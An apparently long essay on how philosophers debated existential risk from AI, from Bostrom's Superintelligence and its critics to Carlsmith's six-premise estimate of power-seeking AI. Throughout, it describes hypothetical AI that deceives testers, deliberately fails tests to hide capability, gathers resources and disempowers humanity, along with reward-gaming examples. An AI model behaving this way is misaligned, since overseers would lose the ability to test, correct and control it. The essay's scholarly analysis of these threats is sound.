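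Omohundro opened the collection by arguing that even a machine built to win chess games might break into computers and rob banks to get resources for playing better. The computational linguist András Kornai argued against Bostrom's view, using the work of Alan Gewirth, a moral philosopher in Kant's tradition, to claim that a sufficiently rational and autonomous artificial agent would necessarily come to understand what is moral. In Bostrom's terms, though, such an agent might understand morality and still have other goals. Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors tested five famous predictions about AI, including one of Omohundro's, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones.

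Omohundro's paper received more than four fifths of the views for the nine articles in *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The journal's contents page recorded 17,559 views for it by June 2015, and 62 for Kornai's. None of the nine had more than two recorded citations, although a year is too short for many to accumulate. According to Müller (2016), the publisher suggested turning the issue into a book because of the downloads. The book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, added two chapters. In one, Daniel Dewey of FHI discussed what could be done about a very fast transition to superintelligence. In the other, Mark Bishop argued that machines would lack consciousness, understanding and insight, so people should worry about military uses of AI instead.

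In 2014 Müller wrote that the field he was helping to set up was in danger of looking "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals. He also doubted whether anything could have real goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain, and said that people would have moral duties towards anything that could feel them. In 2016 he complained that writers on existential risk ignored the older debates about consciousness and meaning, while critics such as Bishop ignored the actual success of AI. He thought each side should take seriously the possibility that it was wrong.

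The word "singularity" did not last as well as the subject. In a 2013 endorsement of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter wrote that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic. A year later Müller wrote that the term was "pretty much discredited in academic circles" because people associated it with Kurzweil's optimism, though he made an exception for Chalmers's paper and the debate about it. No contributor to Müller's journal issue used the term for the future of AI.

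### A survey of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom also sent a questionnaire to four groups to find out what experts expected, and they published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad outcome |
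|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in the 2012 Oxford conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

The last column combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad", which meant an existential catastrophe. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 per cent among five possible outcomes. On average they gave 31 per cent to the two bad ones, which does not mean that 31 per cent of experts expected a bad outcome. Existential catastrophe alone received 18 per cent on average, but only 8 per cent among the most cited authors. The median respondent gave a 75 per cent chance that machines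 would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Among the most cited authors the median was 50 per cent.

The sample has serious limits. Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the largest group consisted mostly of researchers committed to building general AI. People who thought the question silly had little reason to reply. Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three did, too few to show whether the others would have answered differently. The median year by which respondents thought the chance would reach 90 per cent was 2075, but this excludes the 28 who answered "never", and including them could only have made it later.

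Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions. They also thought the answers were reason enough to study the risks, and this more modest conclusion would hold even if the true averages were considerably lower. But in his 2014 editorial, Müller cited the survey as the estimate of "technical experts" for a machine that surpasses human ability in nearly all respects. The survey question was about something much weaker, and many respondents did not do technical work. He added that even a 3 per cent chance of a crash would make someone get off a plane. The comparison is persuasive only if there are grounds for putting the risk from AI that high, and a poll of this kind is weak evidence for any particular figure.

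### Who was writing

Few of the writers on AI risk in these collections held ordinary university posts in philosophy. Co-editor Eric Steinhart's online contents page, titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 25 authors for the 19 chapters after the introduction. Four were academic philosophers: Perconti, Diane Proudfoot, David Roden and Selmer Bringsjord. At least four worked for the Singularity Institute, soon renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. None came from FHI. Three of the four philosophers wrote for the sceptical part of the book, and Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that belief in the singularity rests on faith. The MIRI authors all wrote for the parts on how superintelligence might arise or why it is a concern.

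The 2014 journal issue had twelve authors apart from Müller. Three were from FHI, one was from MIRI, and none held a post in an ordinary philosophy department. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) added Dewey and Bishop, making fourteen authors apart from Müller, five of them from the two institutes. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so its four contributors could generously be counted as philosophers. Müller edited this book, the journal issue, the special issue with Bostrom's paper and the volume that contained the survey. A philosopher who knew only these publications could easily have thought the field was broader than it was.

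Well-known philosophers did come to Müller's conferences to discuss AI in general. PT-AI's *Announcement & Call for Papers* for the second one, at Oxford in 2013, lists Daniel Dennett and Luciano Floridi among the invited speakers. The subject also reached students through *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosophers Keith Frankish and William Ramsey. Its chapter on ethics, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2014), discusses near-term problems and the moral status of machines as well as how to make AI safe as it approaches and then passes the human level. The handbook thus presented the risk from superintelligence as one of several topics in the ethics of AI. The chapter came from the same two institutes, since Bostrom worked at FHI and Yudkowsky at MIRI.

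## How established philosophers received Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014 to 2017

In *Superintelligence*, a book from Oxford University Press, Bostrom (2014) combined the theses of his earlier papers into one long argument that machine superintelligence is dangerous. He also explained why the obvious precautions might fail and looked for better ones. Brundage (2015) noted in the journal *Futures* that the earlier literature had consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging collections and books by journalists.

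The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had helped to organise the 2012 Oxford conference, found little new in the book. Goertzel (2015) wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all its main ideas, and that Bostrom had treated them more formally, as Chalmers had done for the singularity. But Bostrom reached far more readers. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were publicly warning about AI at about the same time, and Goertzel suspected that the book had influenced them.

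### The argument of the book

Bostrom makes his case in prose spread over several chapters. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to let it take control of the world.
2. Its final goal could be almost anything, and need not include human welfare.
3. Whatever its goal, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit, including the ones people need to live.
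4. Its designers cannot rely on giving it a harmless-sounding goal, because it might fulfil that goal in a way they would hate.
5. They cannot rely on testing it either, because a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it.
6. So, unless people solve these problems in advance, an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

Bostrom sketched the idea of an unrivalled first superintelligence in 2003, then named its advantage and defended the idea at length in the book. If a machine went from human-level to vastly superhuman ability within days, a rival project a few months behind would have no time to catch up, but if it took decades, several projects might stay level and no single machine would dominate. The claims about goals and resources are the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from his 2012 paper.

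Bostrom calls the problem with harmless-sounding goals "perverse instantiation". A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its designers forbade it to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. The machine might know what its designers meant and still have no reason to act on it, because its goal is only what they specified.

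The "treacherous turn" develops the 2012 paper's point that a machine might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal. Bostrom uses it to answer proposals to observe a system's behavior before trusting it. A system with dangerous goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and might fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

A treacherous turn can begin without deceit. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of pleasing its sponsor. For a long time it does this best by being useful, but eventually it becomes clever enough to see that it could please him more by turning him into a grinning idiot. If it is already too powerful to be stopped, it does so. If not, it hides the idea until it is. Its goal stays the same throughout, and its behaviour before it had the idea was not deceptive.

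The word "default" in Bostrom's conclusion can mean what would happen if nobody made a special effort, or what will probably happen. Bostrom hedges his summary, writing that the first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike human ones and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources, so the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". The philosopher Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, also reads the thesis cautiously, as a claim about a plausible default.

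Like the two theses of 2012, these premises do not show that catastrophe is likely. To show even that it is possible, Bostrom needs his steps to be possible together, not just individually. A coin could land heads or tails, but it could not do both on one toss. His steps seem to be possible together, but this does not establish how probable they are together.

### Searle and the need for a mind

In October 2014 John Searle, a philosopher of mind at Berkeley, reviewed *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books*, along with a book by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information. Searle was best known for his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, in which a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

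Searle thought the danger Bostrom described was not real because computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as someone's being conscious, from facts that depend on observers. In his example, as the educational site COVE summarises it, a computer adds two and two, but its output means nothing until a person interprets it, so by itself the machine is not really computing. He accepted, as The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reported, that someone might program robots to kill, but he denied that computers could set out to do it on their own.

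Searle anticipated the reply that only behaviour matters. He agreed that it doesn't matter whether a machine that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. But he thought people who fear a superintelligence fear its malice, and that malice has to be real to be worth fearing. The computer scientist Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what machines do. In 2010, Chalmers had set aside Searle's earlier doubts about machine minds for much the same reason.

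Hibbard was right, and Bostrom's argument does not involve malice, since his paperclip maker is not hostile to people. One can test whether the argument relies on consciousness elsewhere by replacing every mental word with a description of behaviour. "The machine wants paperclips" becomes "the machine reliably selects actions that lead to more paperclips", and "It deceives its keepers" becomes "it produces reassuring output whenever it calculates that other output would get it switched off". No step becomes less plausible when reworded this way. D'Alessandro, Kirk‐Giannini and Adam Bales later made the same point, saying that the argument needs systems that are good at the tasks that bring power, whether or not they are conscious or have humanlike beliefs.

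Searle could have objected that an unconscious machine would never become capable enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But that would be an odd objection from him, since he designed the Chinese room to show perfect behaviour without understanding. He also gave little support for the wider claim. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, pointed out that he argued from the difference between a spell-checker and a human mind, which leaves open what other programs might be like. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credited him with drawing out ambiguities in the concept of mind but found that he had barely addressed Bostrom's ideas.

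Searle's review started an argument about Floridi's work rather than Bostrom's. The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Floridi, who called the treatment of his book shallow, and a reply in which Searle repeated his criticisms of Floridi's theory of information. Neither man mentioned superintelligence, but they largely agreed about machines. Floridi wrote that digital technologies cannot think and that they outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". This view does not answer the worry that capable machines may have no understanding of human values.

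### Dennett and Floridi on distraction

Dennett had opposed Searle for decades and thought that a machine could in principle have a mind, but he was no more worried than Searle. In a short piece about machines that think, published on the website Edge in January 2015, he compared the singularity to an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a thrilling ending. He thought it distracted people from a danger that required no breakthrough. People, he argued, were handing decisions to machines that understood nothing, and were losing the skills needed to take those decisions back. Doctors who rely on diagnostic software, for instance, may become worse at diagnosis.

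Dennett's concern about dependence was reasonable, and writers on gradual loss of control took up a similar theme in the 2020s. But it is a weak objection to Bostrom, because both dangers could be real, and a society that gives authority to incompetent machines is unlikely to withhold it from competent ones. Dennett allowed that superintelligence was possible in principle and did not say which later step in Bostrom's argument he rejected. His essay was very short, though, and Edge had not asked him to review the book.

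Floridi gave more of an argument in *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay in the online magazine *Aeon*. He described two rival faiths. "Singularitarians" expect superintelligence and fear it, while "AItheists", among whom he counted Searle, insist that true AI is impossible. Floridi thought both were wasting everyone's time. He accepted that true AI was logically possible but found it utterly implausible, since nobody knew how to begin building it.

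Floridi's best point is that a true conditional about superintelligence is no reason to worry unless there is some real chance that superintelligence will appear. Singularitarians say that if it appeared, people would be in deep trouble. Floridi agreed, but added that people would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. It is also not enough that superintelligence *could* appear. Someone who already feels unwell has reason to plan for being ill tomorrow, but nobody has reason to plan for the possibility that they are a butterfly dreaming of being human.

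Floridi was right to demand evidence that superintelligence was probable, and many writers on AI risk had been careless about this. But he also had to show that superintelligence was only a logical possibility and not a realistic one. Bostrom had given reasons to think it was realistic. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, and many researchers expected machines to match it within the century. Floridi's evidence was mainly that the machines of his day were unintelligent and that nobody knew how to do better. That evidence has since weakened. Less than a decade later, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini opened their survey with systems that converse, write computer code and score highly in standardised tests. Floridi could reply that these systems still succeed without intelligence, but he would then be using "intelligence" in Searle's sense, and the danger does not depend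 on machines being intelligent in that sense.

### Goertzel's critique

Goertzel, an AI researcher rather than a philosopher, was trying to build the kind of system that Bostrom feared. His essay appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Like Bostrom, he thought superintelligence was possible, expected it to come from machines that improve themselves, and thought such machines would probably drift from their original goals. But he doubted that they were likely to wipe people out.

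Like Floridi, Goertzel objected that Bostrom had not shown that what is possible is also probable, but he identified the specific claims where this happens. Bostrom claims that almost any goal could "in principle" go with high intelligence. Goertzel replied that the laws of physics also allow, in principle, someone's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao. Bostrom claims that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek the same useful things. Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent, and said that nobody knew. He also noted that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but wrote none asking whether the default was utopia. He found no sentence in which Bostrom says outright that ordinary AI research will probably kill everyone, but he thought Bostrom suggested it on many pages.

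Goertzel's most useful objection, which also applies to the 2012 theses, is that the range of possible minds is a poor guide to the ones people will build. Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues often said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about people. But people will build and teach AI systems, and the descendants of those systems will inherit something from that. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini agreed that defenders of the argument should say more about the goals that real systems are likely to have. However, a system can be shaped by its training and still not be what its trainers wanted. Human influence makes good goals more likely than they would be in a mind picked at random, but they could still be unlikely.

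Goertzel also doubted that superintelligent systems would preserve themselves and their goals. He argued that in a contest between machines, the winner might be the one free to build successors quite unlike itself. That would count against part of the instrumental convergence thesis, but it would not make people much safer. A machine whose only goal was to build the most powerful successor would still need resources, and nobody would have chosen the successor's goals.

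He called perverse instantiation a problem for machines that maximise an explicitly stated quantity. He thought a machine that absorbed human values by living among people might avoid it, though he granted that it could learn the wrong lessons. He saw no special reason to expect a treacherous turn, and proposed experiments to study when weaker AI systems turn on their makers and whether a close relationship with those makers prevents it. This is sensible advice, but Bostrom predicts the turn for systems that have become strong enough to win, and experiments on weaker ones can show only how the tendency develops.

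### Danaher and sceptical theism

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway who also writes philosophy, worked through the book in 2014 on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, where he restated the case for doom as an argument from three theses. In "Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters" (*Minds and Machines*, 2015), he granted those theses for the sake of argument and concentrated on the treacherous turn. Earlier critics had compared believers in the singularity to religious believers, usually to mock them. Danaher wrote with sympathy and drew a narrower comparison, with the sceptical theists' argument about God.

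Many philosophers have argued that evil is evidence against the existence of God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Suffering that no greater good requires is called "gratuitous". In a well-known example by William Rowe, a deer dies slowly in a forest fire and nobody ever knows. No good seems to come of it, so Rowe infers that probably none does, and that there is probably no God.

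Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems gratuitous" to "is probably gratuitous". They say that humans know only some of the goods there are and some of the ways in which goods depend on evils, and have no reason to think the ones they know are representative. God would know the rest. So people's failure to see a point in the deer's suffering is not good evidence that it has none.

One reply to Bostrom is to take a precaution Chalmers had discussed, testing an AI in a simulated world and releasing it only if it behaves well. This reply assumes that an AI that seems benevolent probably is. Bostrom rejects that inference with the treacherous turn, in which a system that plans further ahead than its testers could behave well during testing to serve a later goal. Danaher says that in both this debate and the one about God and evil, someone protects an important belief about a vastly superior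 mind by denying that people can judge that mind from what they observe.

Unlike God, a superintelligence would have limited power and knowledge and would not have created the universe. Sceptical theists discount apparent evil, whereas Bostrom discounts apparent goodness. Danaher did not think these differences destroyed the parallel between Bostrom and the sceptical theists. He allowed that Bostrom might accept some amount of good behaviour as sufficient evidence of safety, but found no passage in which Bostrom said so.

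The comparison matters because critics say that sceptical theism has unacceptable consequences. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree in a wood, bleeding and close to death, obviously should help. But a sceptical theist has to admit that, for all anyone knows, the child's agony is necessary for some greater good, and so seems to have no basis for deciding whether to help. Sceptical theists have replies to this objection. Danaher did not judge whether they succeed, but asked whether accepting the treacherous turn argument has similar consequences.

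He argued that it might. If an AI could hide its intelligence by failing tests on purpose, then a dangerous one might already exist. Perhaps Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, was just waiting for its moment. Danaher thought that this could be taken in two opposite ways:

- It might be a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an idea by showing that it has absurd consequences. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and everyone rightly ignores him in daily life. If Bostrom is only applying Hume's doubt to machines, people should ignore him too and go on testing.
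- It might be a reason to worry much more than Bostrom does. People have no idea what a superintelligence could think of, so perhaps suspicion is the right attitude. Then they should stop all AI research now and hope that it isn't too late.

Danaher did not choose between them, but he noted one reason why suspicion makes more sense for an AI than for God. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence about his intentions. They would see an AI only in an artificial test, which would give them much less evidence. He concluded that both sides need to decide how probable a scenario must be before anyone should act on it.

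The choice is less stark than it looks, because good behaviour can be strong evidence in some cases and worthless in others. What matters is how likely a dangerous system would be to fail the test. Suppose that before any testing there is an even chance that a system is safe, that safe systems always pass, and that a dangerous one has a probability *s* of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others. After *n* passes, the probability that the system is safe is

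1 / (1 + (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

If *s* is 5 per cent, 50 clean tests raise the probability of safety from 50 to about 93 per cent. If *s* is zero, the probability stays at 50 per cent however many clean tests there are.

Nobody needs to suspect Watson, because it showed no sign of being able to represent its testers, let alone fool them, so a dangerous tendency would probably have shown up in testing. Bostrom is also not just repeating Hume's doubt about induction, because the sun does not behave differently when people are watching, but a system that can predict its testers might. It is therefore not absurd to trust tests of weak systems and distrust the same tests of very strong ones.

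It is hard to know when *s* has become small, especially if systems can hide their abilities. Bostrom thinks there may be a short period before a system realises that it should deceive people. In the sponsor example, *s* is zero without any deceit, because the system has not yet thought of the harmful plan. Danaher concentrated on deception, but testing is just as useless against this simpler problem.

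Danaher mentions another objection to sceptical theism that he could have used against Bostrom. If people cannot know what God would do, they cannot use claims about what God would do as evidence that he exists. Similarly, if nobody can understand a superintelligence, it is unclear how Bostrom can predict that it would gather resources. A questioner in Bostrom's *Science AMA Series* session (2014) illustrated the worry with a bear writing about superbears, who would make them bigger and stronger, with longer claws, and would never think of a human being. The best reply is that one can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. The beginner can predict this only by knowing what the champion is trying to do, so Bostrom still needs some confidence about what a superintelligence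 would pursue.

### Reviews in philosophy journals

Paul Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, published a five-page review titled *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence* in the same issue of *Minds and Machines* as Danaher's paper. Thorn took Bostrom's main thesis to be that there are credible reasons to think AI poses a significant risk to humanity's future, and he judged that Bostrom had defended it successfully. He planned to teach a course from the book, one chapter a week.

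Thorn's one real objection suggests that the danger is greater than Bostrom thought. A machine with good goals could still do terrible harm if it had wildly false beliefs. Bostrom thought this problem fairly manageable because, under certain conditions, reasoners who start with different opinions come to agree as they update on plenty of shared evidence. Thorn replied that someone must first tell the machine what to count as evidence, and that philosophers have no agreed account of this. He recognised that other readers might think Bostrom had overestimated some dangers, but he thought the stakes were high enough to take the warnings seriously.

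Web searches find no reviews of *Superintelligence* in *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review* or *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, an online journal that reviews a large share of new philosophy books. Such searches are less reliable than checking the contents of every issue, and could miss a short notice. The book did attract interest elsewhere. PhilArchive, a free archive of philosophy papers, records more than 8,000 downloads of Thorn's review. In "Machine Smart", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the reviewer called the argument serious but doubted that anyone could do much about the outcome while the path to superintelligence was unknown.

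The most famous philosophers who responded dismissed the danger in magazines and on a website, where no referee would ask them to address the steps of the book's argument. Searle denied a claim about malice that Bostrom had not made. Dennett and Floridi objected to the general idea of the singularity. In refereed journals, Thorn largely agreed with Bostrom, and Danaher examined one part of the argument closely without reaching a verdict. Goertzel, who works outside philosophy, came closest to a full answer, though he accepted most of Bostrom's premises.

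Superintelligence was harder to answer in full than it needed to be, because Bostrom scattered his qualifications through the book and critics had to decide what the argument was before attacking it. Danaher extracted three premises, and in 2017 Betz set out the central argument in a notation for mapping arguments by computer, listing each supporting claim separately.

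## From a book-length case to numbered premises, 2018 to 2022

Around 2019 several writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, suggested that the arguments for worrying about AI had shifted since *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had concentrated on a machine that improves very fast and overtakes everyone else. Later writers often pictured many systems improving over years. Those systems would come from machine learning, in which engineers use an automatic process to adjust a program until it performs well, rather than writing out a goal. It was no longer clear which of Bostrom's claims the newer arguments needed, or whether refuting one of those claims would do much to weaken the case for worrying about AI.

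In an online report of 2020, Ngo reduced the case for AI risk to four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will be misaligned with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gave six premises and assigned a probability to each. In the same year, two critics reduced the argument to two premises.

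### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The critics were Müller, who had covered the subject in the first edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, and Michael Cannon. Their paper, "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", appeared in *Ratio*, a general philosophy journal. They took the standard argument to have these premises:

1. Artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control.
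2. More or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.

If both premises are true, a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence and nobody could stop it, so it is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which they thought includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill in choosing means that Bostrom had in mind. They imagined a machine built to win at Go that can work out that bribing its opponent would help and that it cannot win if someone turns it off. If it can also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, it may not keep its goal. If it can't, they doubted that it would be clever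 enough to threaten humanity. They concluded that this argument for the danger is invalid, not that AI is safe.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a machine able to consider a thought would be moved by it. A machine could understand exactly what people mean by honour and still have Go as its only goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any self-examination that changed them, and people are the standard example of general intelligence. One reading of "intelligence" also fits both premises. A machine that plans superbly in politics, engineering and war has a general range of abilities, whether or not it ever questions its goal, and that range is what it would need to get out of control.

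Leonard Dung defended orthogonality in "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (*Analysis*, 2024). He considered the views that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other and that anyone who grasps objective moral truths will be motivated by them. He argued that neither shows that a superintelligence must have good goals, and that current AI research gives further reason to think it could have bad ones. This seems right, though Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that high intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice.

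### Two surveys of the danger

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide readership in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the main threats to humanity's future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six from all causes and one in ten from misaligned AI, though he explained the AI figure only briefly. "How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?" (2021), a chapter by Karina Vold and Daniel Harris in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, separated three worries: that people could not control advanced AI, that a race to build it could disrupt the world, and that states could use it as a weapon. Only the worry about control requires AI systems to pursue goals of their own, so objections to the orthogonality thesis don't address the other two.

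### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and employed him at the time, to set out what he called the "core argument" for concern. The background to this argument is the idea that intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force in the world, so building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". Other writers had supported this idea by pointing out that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and now decide what happens to them. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but not conclusive, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

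Carlsmith concentrated on power, meaning whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, capable agents have reason to seek it. He contrasted such agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. Systems that did not seek power might still cause a great deal of harm, but he thought people would probably notice and contain the problem before it threatened everyone.

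The argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

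Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only a Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an APS system, because the model need not be using the plan to achieve anything. An APS system need not be superintelligent, since it might excel at only a few tasks. It also doesn't have to maximise expected utility or have one fixed goal, the way Bostrom's paperclip maker does.

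The argument is that, by 2070:

1. Timelines. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
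5. Disempowerment. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. The argument is valid, since anyone who accepts all six premises has accepted that the catastrophe will happen, so any dispute must be about how probable the premises are. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

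He gave the timelines premise 65 per cent, relying partly on his colleagues' forecasts. He gave the incentives premise 80 per cent because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks that people want machines to do. Most of the remaining 20 per cent was for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead.

The premise of alignment difficulty gives a reason to expect designers to get the goals wrong, which Bostrom's two theses of 2012 could not provide. Engineers can reward a system only for behaviour they can measure, and it may learn something they did not intend. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe two small cases. In the first, the designers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In the second, a system acquired a habit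 that suited only its training. It learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and went on collecting them where there were no monsters.

Carlsmith gave this premise only a 40 per cent probability, even though he expected a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build. A system need only behave well in the situations it meets, and its makers can limit its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He thought a system that passed by deceiving its testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, was possible but a fairly specific case. Developers might also deploy a system they had doubts about, because it was profitable or a rival was about to deploy one.

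He assigned 65 per cent to high-impact failures. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought companies and governments would try hard to avoid losses on that scale, especially after seeing smaller accidents. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the less responsible developers to put pressure on the rest.

He gave disempowerment 40 per cent, since a system that seeks power may not get it. It would need computers, money, and either automated factories or human help, and its opponents would have AI too. Severe accidents might lead to bans, as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. People have also mostly refrained from human cloning. Such corrections could fail if capabilities grew very fast, or if safe methods cost so much that careful developers fell behind. Unlike Bostrom's argument,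 his does not depend on a single machine taking over. Humans, for example, control the future of chimpanzees even though no one person or institution rules the world.

Carlsmith gave the premise about catastrophe a probability of 95 per cent, though he admitted that he had not thought about it very much. He did not claim that humans have a right to rule over machines. He allowed that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be the right course, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

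The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent by 2070. It is easy to move. If someone raises alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40 to 80 per cent and leaves the rest alone, the product becomes 21 per cent. If someone lowers both to 10 per cent, it becomes 0.3 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it was now over 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises had changed.

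The numbers look more exact than they are, and Carlsmith repeatedly warned against relying on them. He also had general doubts, because the scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with already worried about it. The 5 per cent estimate still seemed low to some readers. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter pointed out that it means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too high.

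### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published most of the results in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and added others later. Four of the reviewers were academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other reviewers included Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. All figures in the table are percentages.

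| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Levinstein (philosopher) | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Tarsney (philosopher) | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace (philosopher) | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
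| Thorstad (philosopher) | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
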